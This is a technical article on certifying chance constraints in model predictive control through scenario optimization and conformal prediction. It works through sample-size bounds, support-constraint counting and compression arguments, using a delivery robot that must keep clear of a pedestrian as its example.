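# Scenario-based and conformal chance constraints for control with learned predictors

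## Chance constraints and learned predictors in control

Scenario optimization and conformal prediction are two statistical methods for certifying, from finite data, that an automatic controller fails no more often than its designer allows. Engineers use them where a controller depends on something nobody can forecast exactly, such as wind, electricity demand or a pedestrian's next steps. The requirement is expressed as a chance constraint, meaning that a condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the failure probability the designer tolerates. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace the first optimization problem with such a constraint to 1958 and note that most older solution methods worked only for particular families of distributions. Such methods are hard to apply to controllers that rely on neural networks,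 because the networks' forecasting errors need not follow any standard distribution.

### A robot and a pedestrian

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a square in T = 50 steps of 0.2 seconds each, while a pedestrian walks across its path. Let xₜ be the robot's position at step t and Yₜ the pedestrian's. The robot's speed and steering commands determine xₜ through known dynamics, but the robot has to forecast the pedestrian's path. This set-up follows *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023), which treats the pedestrian's whole path as one random draw from an unknown distribution and assumes that the robot's movements don't change that distribution. This assumption fails once people step aside for the robot.

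The forecast comes from a learned predictor, a model fitted to data to forecast the motion of other agents or the system's own states. Here the predictor is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. It takes the pedestrian's positions up to step t and outputs Ŷ(τ|t), the forecast position at a later step τ. A plain LSTM does not estimate how far off that position may be.

Model predictive control (MPC), long used in chemical plants and oil refineries, uses the forecast to choose the robot's inputs. At every step the controller solves an optimization problem over a planning horizon of H steps. It minimizes an objective function to find inputs that move the robot towards its goal while keeping every planned position clear of the forecast one. The controller then applies only the first of those inputs, measures both positions again and solves the problem again. With H = 10, each plan covers two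 seconds of a ten-second mission. Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, ran this kind of loop every 100 milliseconds on a real delivery robot, with a network of only 5,800 parameters as the predictor. *CoCoNav* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that moves through crowds in a similar way.

An open-loop controller computes all 50 inputs before the robot sets off, then applies them in order. A closed-loop, or feedback, controller computes its inputs from measurements made along the way. MPC is closed-loop, although each plan inside it is an open-loop sequence. For the robot, the difference is the age of the forecasts it acts on. At departure, a forecast for step 50 is ten seconds ahead and may be metres off, so an open-loop plan needs a very wide safety margin, and there may be no plan that provides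 it. Under MPC, the robot acts at step 50 on a forecast made one step earlier.

### One step and a whole mission

Let the robot be safe when it keeps at least half a metre from the pedestrian. A chance constraint for one step reads

P( ‖xₜ − Yₜ‖ ≥ 0.5 ) ≥ 1 − ε,

and the designer may impose it separately at every t. A chance constraint for the whole mission reads

P( ‖xₜ − Yₜ‖ ≥ 0.5 for all t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − ε.

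Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, call these stage-wise and mission-wide constraints. They avoid the common term "joint chance constraint" because others have used it for either one, and for a constraint on only the steps inside the planning horizon.

A limit on the risk at each step can allow a much higher risk over the whole mission. If the robot runs a 1% risk of coming too close to a person at each of 50 steps, and the steps are independent, it completes the mission safely with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, which leaves a 39% risk of coming too close at least once. Independence is a poor assumption for walking, since a person who has strayed from the forecast at step 20 has probably strayed at step 21 too. The mission risk would be only 1% if every mission with a failure failed at all 50 steps, and would reach 50%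 if no mission had more than one failure.

That 50% is the upper limit under any form of dependence, because Boole's inequality (the union bound) caps the probability of at least one failure at the sum of the individual probabilities. A designer who wants a mission risk of at most ε over T steps can therefore allow ε/T at each step, which is 0.1% for a 5% risk over 50 steps. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, object that this becomes very conservative on long missions, because the allowance per step shrinks towards zero and the chance constraint turns into a hard one. They attribute the conservatism to the correlation between steps, which the bound ignores. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, derives a sharper rule that multiplies probabilities when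 the errors are known to be independent. For the robot, this rule raises the allowance only from 0.100% to 0.103% per step, so nearly all the conservatism comes from failures that cluster.

The optimization problem in MPC contains only predicted steps, so it is easy to overlook safety over the whole mission. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that constraining each time point of a predicted trajectory separately does not give the same level of safety for the trajectory the system actually follows. *Scenario-Based Trajectory Optimization in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2021), which presents a method for planning among moving obstacles, also gives its guarantee stage by stage. In 2022, Wang and Gros knew of no MPC scheme for uncertain systems that rigorously guaranteed a mission-wide constraint. In 2023, Lindemann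 and colleagues stated a guarantee for the whole mission, provided the planning problem has a solution at every step.

Even a valid mission-wide guarantee only gives the probability of safety at the start of the mission. A robot that starts with a 95% chance of finishing safely may, after some bad luck, have a much lower chance by step 20. Wang and Gros proved that the remaining probability of safety does not fall on average across all the ways the early steps can go well, but it can fall a long way in a particular run.

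### Why the constraint is hard to impose

The most obvious obstacle is that nobody knows the distribution of Y, because an engineer has recordings of people walking but no formula for how they walk.

Even with a formula for the probability density, checking a single plan against the mission-wide constraint would require integrating that density over every pedestrian path that stays clear of the robot. With 50 steps and two coordinates per step, this integral has 100 dimensions. Geng and Xie describe the general task as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. They say that Monte Carlo simulation is perhaps the only general method, and that it too can require too much computation.

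Finding the best plan is harder still, because the set of acceptable plans is usually not convex, meaning that a blend of two acceptable plans may be unacceptable. The robot can pass in front of the pedestrian or behind, but not halfway between. The set can be nonconvex even when each possible outcome imposes a convex constraint. A plan meets a 5% target if it is safe for at least 95% of the outcomes, whichever those are. Each choice of outcomes to exclude gives its own set of acceptable plans, and the union of these sets may not be convex.

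A Gaussian error model removes much of this difficulty. It assumes that the pedestrian's true position is normally distributed around the forecast, so a mean and a covariance matrix describe the error completely. For a single linear constraint, the integral then has a closed form. Suppose the robot only has to stop short of the pedestrian along one axis, and the forecast error on that axis has mean zero and standard deviation σ. The chance constraint becomes an ordinary constraint with an extra margin of Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)·σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.2 metres, a 1% risk needs 2.33 × 0.2 ≈ 0.47 metres on top of the normal clearance, and a 0.1% risk needs 0.62 metres. The additional 0.15 metres is enough to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.1% only if large errors are as rare as the Gaussian model assumes.

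Gaussian predictions of pedestrian motion can be poorly calibrated. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) measured how often pedestrians' true positions fell inside the predicted regions. For Social-LSTM, a widely used network, the 99% region contained about 89% of the positions on average over four recorded scenes, so a nominal risk of 1% was actually about 11%. In the ETH scene, where the small data set had led to overfitting, the region contained only about 82%. The innermost region should have contained 39% of the positions but contained 54%. The predicted distribution was therefore too wide near the center and too narrow at the edge, and no single rescaling can correct both errors.

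Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues retrained several predictors to match the Gaussian proportions and put them into an MPC planner. With one network, collisions in the most crowded scene fell from 29% of runs to 15%, but with Social-LSTM in the ETH scene they rose from 9% to 16%. Padding the covariance is not a safe alternative either. In simulated crowds, *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) found that overconfident forecasts led to safety violations, but inflated uncertainty did not reliably make the robot cautious. Gaussian forecasts are still common. In the navigation tests of *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026), for example, the controller receives every predictor's forecasts as a mixture of Gaussians.

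A predictor calibrated on recorded walks may not stay calibrated when it is used on a robot. Aslam and colleagues scored their network both on the ETH recordings and while it was steering a robot. Its average position error was lower on the robot (0.53 against 0.64), but the variance of its forecasts fell sevenfold, and the distance between forecast and truth, measured in units of the predicted spread, rose from 3.0 to 5.1. The forecasts narrowed faster than the errors did, which looks more like overconfidence than the broader, more cautious forecasting the paper describes. The comparison rests on ten short runs with one to three pedestrians.

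### What a guarantee from data can mean

A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds whatever distribution produced the data. It still requires an assumption about how the data were generated, usually that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each item comes from the same distribution and none carries information about another. Recordings of strangers walking, made at randomly chosen times, fit this assumption well enough.

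Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. and is often enough. Data are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. For example, walks might all be recorded on one randomly chosen day, when rain may have made everybody hurry. One fast walk makes the next more likely to be fast, so the walks are not independent, but their order carries no information. The successive positions within a single walk are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would produce a path that jumps around the square. The robot example therefore treats each whole walk as one data point.

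Exchangeability alone gives a simple guarantee, even if the forecast errors are not Gaussian. Suppose an engineer records the size of the forecast error in each of 99 walks and uses the largest as the robot's margin. If the next walk is exchangeable with those 99 and no two errors are the same size, each of the 100 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the next error exceeds the margin with probability 1 in 100.

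That 1% is a marginal guarantee, a probability averaged over the draw of both the calibration data and the test case. Checking such a guarantee requires drawing new calibration data for each repetition, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. They simulated a robot that had to use noisy sensors to find two places, and repeated the experiment 500 times with a target of 95%. The bound held in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the repetitions for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 items, respectively.

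An engineer who calibrates one robot draws the data only once, and may have recorded 99 unusually predictable people. A data-conditional guarantee accounts for this by ensuring that the failure probability is at most ε with probability at least 1 − β over the data drawn, where β is the allowed chance of unlucky data. If the walks are i.i.d., the errors are continuously distributed, and the margin is the largest of 99 misses, a formula in Calafiore gives (1 − ε)⁹⁹ as the chance that the true failure probability exceeds ε. This chance is 37% at ε = 1%, so more than a third of engineers who calibrated this way would be running a robot with a risk above 1%. At ε = 3%, the chance is 4.9%. The same 99 walks therefore support a marginal claim of 1%, or a data-conditional claim of 3% with β = 5%.

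Scenario optimization and conformal prediction both give distribution-free guarantees of this kind, but they have different inputs and outputs, as O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) explain in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*. Scenario optimization uses N independent samples of the uncertainty, here N pedestrian walks, together with a cost and a constraint on d decision variables, here the robot's inputs. It imposes the constraint for every sample and returns a decision, here the plan, with a bound on its violation probability, the chance that a new walk breaks the constraint. The standard bound depends on N and d and is data-conditional. Conformal prediction uses a trained predictor, N calibration walks kept out of its training, a target ε and a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a forecast missed. It ranks the scores and returns a prediction region,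 a set around the forecast that contains the true position with probability at least 1 − ε. In the basic version, this guarantee is marginal. Conformal prediction does not produce a plan, so MPC must still find a path around the region. It also does not improve the forecast, and Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that it uses scarce recordings for calibration without making a poor predictor any better.

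## Scenario programs and the sample size they need

Setting the robot's margin to the largest of 99 forecast errors amounts to solving a scenario program with one decision variable. A plan has more variables, and each one lets the optimizer fit the plan more closely to the particular walks in the sample. Choosing a plan therefore requires more samples than choosing a margin, and for convex programs an exact formula gives the required number.

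### From a chance constraint to N constraints

Let θ be the vector of d decision variables and δ one outcome of the uncertainty. The convex chance-constrained program is

minimize cᵀθ over θ in Θ, subject to P( f(θ, δ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where Θ is a convex set and f is convex in θ for every δ. The function f can represent many constraints at once, as the largest of them.

Suppose the robot follows a pedestrian down a passage too narrow for overtaking. This removes the choice between passing in front and passing behind, which made the earlier problem nonconvex. The robot plans H = 10 steps of 0.2 seconds, and its decision variables are the ten speeds v₁, …, v₁₀, so d = 10. After k steps it has reached xₖ = 0.2(v₁ + … + vₖ). The outcome δ consists of the pedestrian's positions Y₁, …, Y₁₀ along the passage, either from a recorded walk or from a forecast plus a recorded forecast error. The robot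 keeps its half-metre distance if xₖ ≤ Yₖ − 0.5 at all ten steps, so f is the largest of the ten differences xₖ − Yₖ + 0.5. Each difference is linear in the speeds, so f is convex. The robot should be as far along as possible at every step, so it maximizes x₁ + … + x₁₀.

The scenario program replaces the chance constraint with N sampled constraints:

minimize cᵀθ over θ in Θ, subject to f(θ, δ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N,

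where δ⁽¹⁾, …, δ⁽ᴺ⁾ are independent draws. This is an ordinary convex program. Its solution θ* is safe for every walk in the sample, but a new walk may still break it, with violation probability V(θ*) = P( f(θ*, δ) > 0 ). Since θ* depends on the sample, V(θ*) is itself random.

The idea comes from *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005), which proposed it as an alternative to both chance-constrained and robust optimization. A robust program imposes the constraint for every possible outcome, which is usually hard to compute and can make the optimal value much worse. In one of the paper's examples, outcomes with a total probability of one in a million raise the optimal value from zero to a million. Earlier work on sampled constraints relied on Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, which needs a separate complexity measure for each class of problem and does not apply when that measure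 is infinite. Calafiore and Campi instead counted the samples that affect the solution.

### Why at most d samples matter

A sampled constraint is a support constraint if removing it changes the optimal solution. In the passage, the pedestrian who is furthest back at step 3 limits how far along the robot can be at that step. A different person may be furthest back at each of the ten steps, so there can be up to ten support constraints, but there is only one if the same slow walker is furthest back throughout. In either case, the engineer could delete all the other walks without changing the plan.

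Calafiore and Campi proved that a convex program in d variables has at most d support constraints. The argument is easiest to follow with d = 2. Suppose constraints 1, 2 and 3 were all support constraints. Dropping constraint 1 would then allow a solution θ₁ that satisfies all the others and has a lower objective value than the optimum θ*. Dropping 2 or 3 would likewise allow θ₂ or θ₃. A line of constant objective value, slightly below the value at θ*, crosses the segments from θ* to θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ at points q₁, q₂ and q₃. By convexity, q₁ satisfies every constraint except perhaps 1, q₂ every constraint except perhaps 2, and q₃ every constraint except perhaps 3. One of the three points, say q₂, lies between the other two. Both q₁ and q₃ satisfy constraint 2, so q₂ does too. Then q₂ satisfies every constraint with a lower objective value than θ*, which contradicts the optimality of θ*.

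With d variables there are d + 1 crossing points in a space of d − 1 dimensions. By Radon's theorem, they split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and any point in the overlap leads to the same contradiction.

### The average violation

The cap on support constraints leads directly to a bound on the average risk. Take N + 1 independent walks, leave one out, plan with the other N and check whether the omitted walk breaks the plan. If it does, putting it back would change the plan, so it is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1 walks. At most d walks can be. Each walk is equally likely to be the one left out, so the omitted walk breaks the plan with probability at most d/(N + 1). This is the expected violation probability:

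E[ V(θ*) ] ≤ d/(N + 1).

With d = 1 and N = 99, the bound gives the same 1 in 100 found earlier for the largest forecast error. The robot in the passage has d = 10, so it needs N = 199 for an expected violation of at most 5%.

This guarantee is marginal. To make it data-conditional, Calafiore and Campi used Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that V(θ*) exceeds ε by E[V(θ*)]/ε. The resulting condition, N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1, requires a very large sample. In the passage example, β = 10⁻⁶ would require almost 200 million walks. Their demonstration, with two variables and ε = β = 0.01, used 19,999 sampled constraints, whereas the exact theory described below requires 662.

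A year later, Calafiore and Campi (2006) applied the method to control in *The scenario approach to robust control design*. They also proved that the violation exceeds ε with probability at most C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ, where C(N, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from N. This bound falls exponentially as N grows, but for small N it can exceed 1 and then gives no information.

### The exact distribution

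Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), found the best possible bound of this kind:

P( V(θ*) > ε ) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than d of N independent events happen, each with probability ε. It does not depend on the distribution of δ or the form of the constraints. For fully supported programs, which have exactly d support constraints with probability one, the two sides are equal.

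The proof begins with a fully supported program and only d samples. Let α be the violation probability of its solution, and F the distribution of α. Now draw m samples, with m ≥ d. Exactly d of them are support constraints, and all C(m, d) possible groups are equally likely. The first d samples form the support group if the other m − d all satisfy the solution that the first d determine, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ for a given α. The probabilities of all the groups add up to one, so

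C(m, d) ∫ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ d.

Only F(α) = αᵈ satisfies all these equations. For d = 1, the violation probability of a plan based on a single walk is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Setting m = N, integrating only over α > ε, and integrating by parts repeatedly gives the binomial sum in the result for N samples.

The proof needs an extra step for programs with fewer than d support constraints. Campi and Garatti replace the solution with a ball around it, enlarged until it touches d constraints. A new constraint that cuts off the solution also cuts into the ball, so the ball's violation probability is at least as high as the solution's. The first part of the proof then applies to the ball, once small random shifts of the constraints have broken any ties. The binomial sum is therefore an upper bound for every convex program that meets the assumptions, whether or not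 it is fully supported.

In the fully supported case, V(θ*) follows a Beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos integrate its density to recover the mean d/(N + 1), so the leave-one-out bound is exact in this case too.

Campi and Garatti illustrate the improvement with 1,650 random points in the plane and the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains them all. The three variables are the strip's slope, height and width. The strip captures at least 99% of the distribution with probability 1 − 10⁻⁵. The 2006 bound gives a lower limit of −47.4 for the same probability, which is uninformative because probabilities are never negative.

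### Ten variables and a 5% risk

The 199 walks that keep the passage robot's average risk at 5% are too few for a data-conditional guarantee. With N = 199, d = 10 and ε = 0.05, the binomial sum is about 0.46. If the program is fully supported, almost half of all datasets of 199 walks would produce a plan with a risk above 5%.

For a sample size that can be worked out by hand, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give the sufficient condition

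N ≥ (2/ε)( ln(1/β) + d ).

With β = 10⁻⁶ this comes to 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 walks after rounding up. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) has a slightly sharper version with d − 1 in place of d, which gives 913. The exact requirement is the smallest N for which the binomial sum is at most β, and a computer can find it immediately by binary search. The sum is 1.009 × 10⁻⁶ at N = 642 and 0.972 × 10⁻⁶ at N = 643, so 643 walks are enough. The first formula's figure of 953 is 48% higher than this.

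The same search gives the exact N at ε = 0.05 for other values of d and β:

| Decision variables | β = 0.01 | β = 10⁻⁶ | β = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 90 | 270 | 539 |
| d = 10 | 371 | 643 | 985 |
| d = 50 | 1,349 | 1,801 | 2,304 |

With ten variables, reducing β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² makes an unlucky sample a million times rarer and requires 53% more walks. Going from ten variables to fifty at β = 10⁻⁶ requires 180% more. In a fully supported program, the violation probability clusters around d/(N + 1), so N has to be well above d/ε before most samples give an acceptable plan. Each additional variable therefore requires at least 1/ε more walks, which is 20 here. Beyond that point, the chance of an unlucky sample falls exponentially with N, so β enters the formula only through its logarithm.

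Campi and colleagues conclude that one can set β to 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰, which is zero for practical purposes. This is reasonable when a computer generates the samples. In one example, they designed a filter with two coefficients to cancel noise in a system with uncertain parameters. The program's third variable was the worst-case output variance, which it minimized. They set ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, drew 5,206 random versions of the system and solved the program with a standard package. With the exact sum, they would have needed only about 2,900 versions.

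A tiny β requires more recorded walks, which are harder to obtain than simulated systems, and it also makes the robot more cautious. With 643 walks, the average risk is at most 10/644, or 1.6%, although the designer allowed 5%. The robot stays further back than it needs to so that even an unlucky sample gives an acceptable plan. With β = 0.01 and 371 walks, the bound rises to 2.7%, closer to the designer's limit.

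A designer short of data gains more by reducing d. If the robot holds a single speed for all ten steps, then d = 1 and 270 walks are enough for β = 10⁻⁶, though the robot will make slower progress. Some problems need fewer scenarios without restricting the robot's choices. Suppose the robot only had to be clear of the pedestrian at step 10. It could still choose ten speeds, but only the walk that ends furthest back could be a support constraint, so 270 walks would again be enough. The required sample size depends on the largest number of support constraints the program can have, known as Helly's dimension, and d is only an upper limit on it. Zhang, Grammatico and colleagues (2016) derived tighter upper limits for problems whose chance constraint has certain structural properties. With a tighter limit, the program needs fewer scenarios, which makes it easier to solve and lowers its optimal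 objective value.

The required sample size N depends only on ε, β and d, not on the dimension of δ, which is ten for a walk in the passage and a hundred for a walk across the square. The number of points in a grid over all possible walks would grow exponentially with that dimension.

The solver can be the limit rather than the data, for example when every sample adds a large matrix inequality. Calafiore proposes solving a smaller program, testing the solution on fresh samples and starting again with new data if it fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 and the test is perfect, the expected number of attempts is 1.67, and the chance of needing more than 23 is below one in a billion. A realistic test uses a finite number of samples and can give the wrong result, which his analysis takes into account. The method suits simulation better than recorded walks, since every test and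 every new attempt uses more data.

### What the bound assumes

**Independent samples.** The proof multiplies the probabilities of separate samples to get the factor (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ, which is valid only if the samples are independent. If the 643 "walks" were copies of one recording, the robot would in effect have planned with N = 1, and a fully supported program with a single speed to choose would have an average violation probability of one half. Overlapping clips from a few long recordings cause a milder version of this problem. The samples must also come from the distribution the robot will encounter, because the distribution that generates the samples also defines the risk, as Calafiore and Campi point out. A controller that influences the people around it can violate both conditions.

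**Convexity.** Without convexity, the number of support constraints can exceed d, and the binomial sum with d terms may then be too small. According to Geng and Xie (2019), in *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach*, the proof uses convexity only to limit this number to d. They schedule power stations that are either on or off, which makes the program nonconvex, but the uncertain supply and demand affect only the continuous variables. For a single-period schedule, they prove that at most one scenario can be a support constraint, the one with the largest error in forecast net demand. The bound then holds with 1 in place of d, provided the support constraints alone determine the optimal cost.

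That proviso can fail when the same outcome appears twice in the sample. If two identical walks limit the robot, removing only one leaves the plan unchanged, so neither is a support constraint, but removing both would change the plan. For convex programs whose feasible set always has an interior, Campi and Garatti's proof handles such cases with small random shifts.

**A unique solution.** Suppose the robot maximizes only its final position x₁₀. Many combinations of speeds may reach the same point, and some bring the robot closer to the pedestrian on the way. The violation probability then depends on which one the solver returns. The leave-one-out argument also fails, because adding a walk might make the solver switch to a different plan with the same x₁₀. A fixed tie-breaking rule restores the guarantee. Campi and Garatti choose the optimal solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, while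 Calafiore and Campi allow any sequence of convex criteria that ends in a single choice.

**Feasibility.** The theorem also requires every possible sample to leave at least one acceptable plan. In the passage, a single recording of someone turning round and walking up to the robot can make the program infeasible if the robot cannot reverse. Campi and Garatti stated without proof that, even when this requirement fails, the same bound limits the probability that a solution exists and has a violation above ε.

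*Random Convex Programs* (Calafiore, 2010) disproves this with a coin-toss example. The program minimizes a single variable θ. Heads requires θ ≥ 1, and tails requires θ to lie between −2 and −1. If two tosses differ, which happens half the time, the program has no solution. If they agree, it has a solution, which the next toss violates with probability 0.5. The probability that a solution exists and has a violation probability above 0.4 is therefore 0.5, which exceeds the binomial sum for d = 1 and N = 2, 0.6² = 0.36.

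The bound fails here because an infeasible program can have d + 1 support constraints. Calafiore proved that adding one more term to the sum, i = d, corrects it. For the robot in the passage, this raises the requirement from 643 walks to 677. The corrected bound still applies only to plans that exist, so the robot needs a safe fallback action when the solver finds no plan.

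## Tighter scenario bounds after the solution is known

The 643 recorded walks are enough to certify the passage robot at 5% risk even if ten different pedestrians limit its plan. In a particular sample, only three may limit it, and one of them may be the person who turned round and walked up to the robot. After seeing this, a designer can delete that unusual recording, or claim a lower risk because so few walks limit the plan. Either step uses the same data twice, so each needs its own bound.

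### Removing samples

After deleting r of the N walks, the designer cannot simply apply the earlier formula to the N − r that remain. They are no longer independent draws, because the designer kept them for being easy. Picallo and Dörfler (2019), in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, restate the bound that Campi and Garatti derived for this case in 2011:

P( V(θ*) > ε ) ≤ C(r + d − 1, r) Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, r + d − 1.

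The designer may pick the r walks to delete by any rule, but the final plan must violate all of them. If the plan satisfies a deleted walk, the designer puts that walk back and deletes another. The program must also be non-degenerate, meaning that keeping only the support constraints leaves the solution unchanged.

For the passage robot with r = 5, the factor in front of the sum is C(14, 5) = 2,002, and the required sample grows from 643 walks to 1,017. Without the factor, 807 walks would be enough. This gap widens quickly as r grows. *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making* (Berger, 2025) compares removal bounds for N = 500, r = 50 and β = 0.05. With ten variables, the factor is about 12.6 billion, and the certified violation probability is 24% with the factor and 14% without it.

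Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos proved that the factor can be dropped if the designer removes constraints in a cascade, which means solving the program, removing constraints that limit the solution, and repeating until r are gone. The result requires non-degeneracy at every stage. Berger objects that the cascade takes more computation and may not find the r deletions that improve the objective most. With a single variable, the factor is 1 for every r, so the cascade is unnecessary. For example, setting the robot's margin to the sixth-largest forecast error is a single-variable scenario program with five removals. Conformal prediction chooses its margin in the same way.

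### Counting the support constraints

A designer can also leave the sample alone and count. Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, let the certified risk depend on the number k of support constraints found after solving. For each k from 0 to d, let ε(k) be the solution between 0 and 1 of

(β/(N + 1)) Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, where the sum runs over m = k, …, N.

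Then, with probability at least 1 − β over the sample, the violation probability is at most ε(k) for the k that the designer counts. The equation has only one solution in that range, and bisection finds it. For the passage robot, with N = 643 and β = 10⁻⁶, the equation gives the following values. The last column shows the best possible bound for a program known in advance to have at most k support constraints.

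| Support constraints k | ε(k), counted after solving | Bound if k is known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 5.0% |

If three walks limit the plan, the designer can claim a bound of 3.8% instead of 5%. If ten walks limit it, one for each variable, then k = d and the bound is 5.9%, which is worse than the a priori bound. Here the new bound is tighter for up to six support constraints. No function ε(k) can beat the a priori bound for every k, because that bound is exact for fully supported programs. The designer also can't compute both bounds and quote the lower one at the same β, because each may fail on different samples.

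The two columns differ because the samples that leave few support constraints may also be the ones that produce risky plans, so counting k support constraints doesn't give the same guarantee as having k variables. Campi and Garatti show that substituting k for d in the old formula and adding up the results gives a false bound.

Their proof extends the one for fully supported programs. Let Fₖ(α) be the probability that, in a program with just k walks, all k are support constraints and the plan's violation probability is at most α. A program with m walks has some number of support constraints between 0 and d, so the probabilities of all the cases add up to one:

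Σₖ C(m, k) ∫ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵏ dFₖ(α) = 1 for every m.

In a fully supported program only the term k = d remains once m ≥ d, which was enough to determine F. Here there are several unknown distributions, and many combinations satisfy all the equations, so the bound has to hold for every such combination. The probability that the claim is wrong is

Σₖ C(N, k) ∫ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ dFₖ(α), with each integral taken over α > ε(k).

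By the definition of ε(k), the term C(N, k)(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ is at most (β/(N + 1)) Σ C(m, k)(1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵏ for such α. Substituting this bound and extending the integrals to all α shows that the expression is at most β times the average of the left-hand sides above for m = 0, …, N. Each left-hand side equals one, so the claim is wrong with probability at most β.

The gain is larger in high dimensions. Campi and Garatti drew 1,000 points from a Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions and computed the smallest sphere containing them, a program with 101 variables. Only 28 points touched the sphere. At β = 10⁻⁶, the a priori bound on the probability that a new point falls outside is 15.17%, while the bound based on the 28 points, ε(28), is 6.71%. The true probability was 3.67%. In 500 repetitions, the number of points touching the sphere stayed between 20 and 43. The true probability never exceeded the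 bound and averaged 44% of it. With the same N and β, the bound would have been about 2.0% for one support constraint and about 16.3% for 101.

To count the support constraints, the designer removes the active constraints (those the solution satisfies with equality) one at a time and checks whether the solution changes. This takes little computation because inactive constraints cannot be support constraints in a convex program.

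Wait-and-judge certifies a plan but doesn't determine how many walks to record for a given ε. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) addresses this by starting with a guess at the number of support scenarios, drawing as many scenarios as that guess requires, and then counting the actual support scenarios. The method draws new scenarios as it runs, which is easier to do with a simulator than by recording pedestrians.

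Picallo and Dörfler combine counting with removal. They multiply the right-hand side of the equation for ε(k) by C(N + r, r), where N is now the number of samples left after the removals. Their test problem, chosen to suit the method, has 30 variables that must stay inside a ball of random radius, so the smallest sampled ball is always the only support constraint. With radii drawn from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, a plan may extend to 1.35 and still meet a 5% target. With β = 10⁻³, the a priori method needs 923 samples and allows an average radius of −0.21, so there is usually no feasible plan. Removing five samples under the 2011 bound raises the average to 0.31 but needs 1,535 samples. The combined method reaches 0.49 with N = 923, which is still less than half of the possible radius.

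### Decisions rebuilt from a few samples

All these bounds depend on a few scenarios determining the solution, which can also happen in procedures that do not solve a convex program. A decision procedure has compression size d if, for any set of scenarios, some subset of at most d of them would lead to the same decision on its own. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the idea in machine learning in 1986.

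The basic argument is short. Fix a group of d walks and suppose that the plan built from them has a violation probability above ε. The other N − d walks played no part in building it, so the chance that they all satisfy it is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. There are C(N, d) possible groups, and the union bound gives

P( V > ε ) ≤ C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.

Calafiore and Campi obtained this bound for convex programs in 2006, but the argument does not require convexity. For N = 643, d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound guarantees a violation probability of at most 9.5%, nearly twice the 5.0% given by the exact convex theory.

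Berger closes most of this gap. He assumes that the order of the scenarios does not affect the decision and that the procedure is stable: adding a scenario that the decision already satisfies leaves the decision unchanged. Now look at the first m walks, with m between d and N. By symmetry, a given group of d among them is the one that determines the plan with probability 1/C(m, d). The remaining N − m walks must then all satisfy a plan with a violation probability above ε. Adding up over the groups gives

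P( V > ε ) ≤ C(N, d) (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵐ / C(m, d),

and the designer may use whichever m makes the right-hand side smallest, which is about d/ε. Setting m = d recovers the old bound. In the passage example the new one certifies 5.6%, or 5% with 724 walks instead of 643. So a designer who can't vouch for convexity or non-degeneracy needs only 13% more data, provided the compression size is known to be at most ten.

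Berger's version for removed scenarios needs neither non-degeneracy nor a plan that violates the removed scenarios. It is less successful, however, because it improves on the older bound with equally weak assumptions only when d is larger than roughly r.

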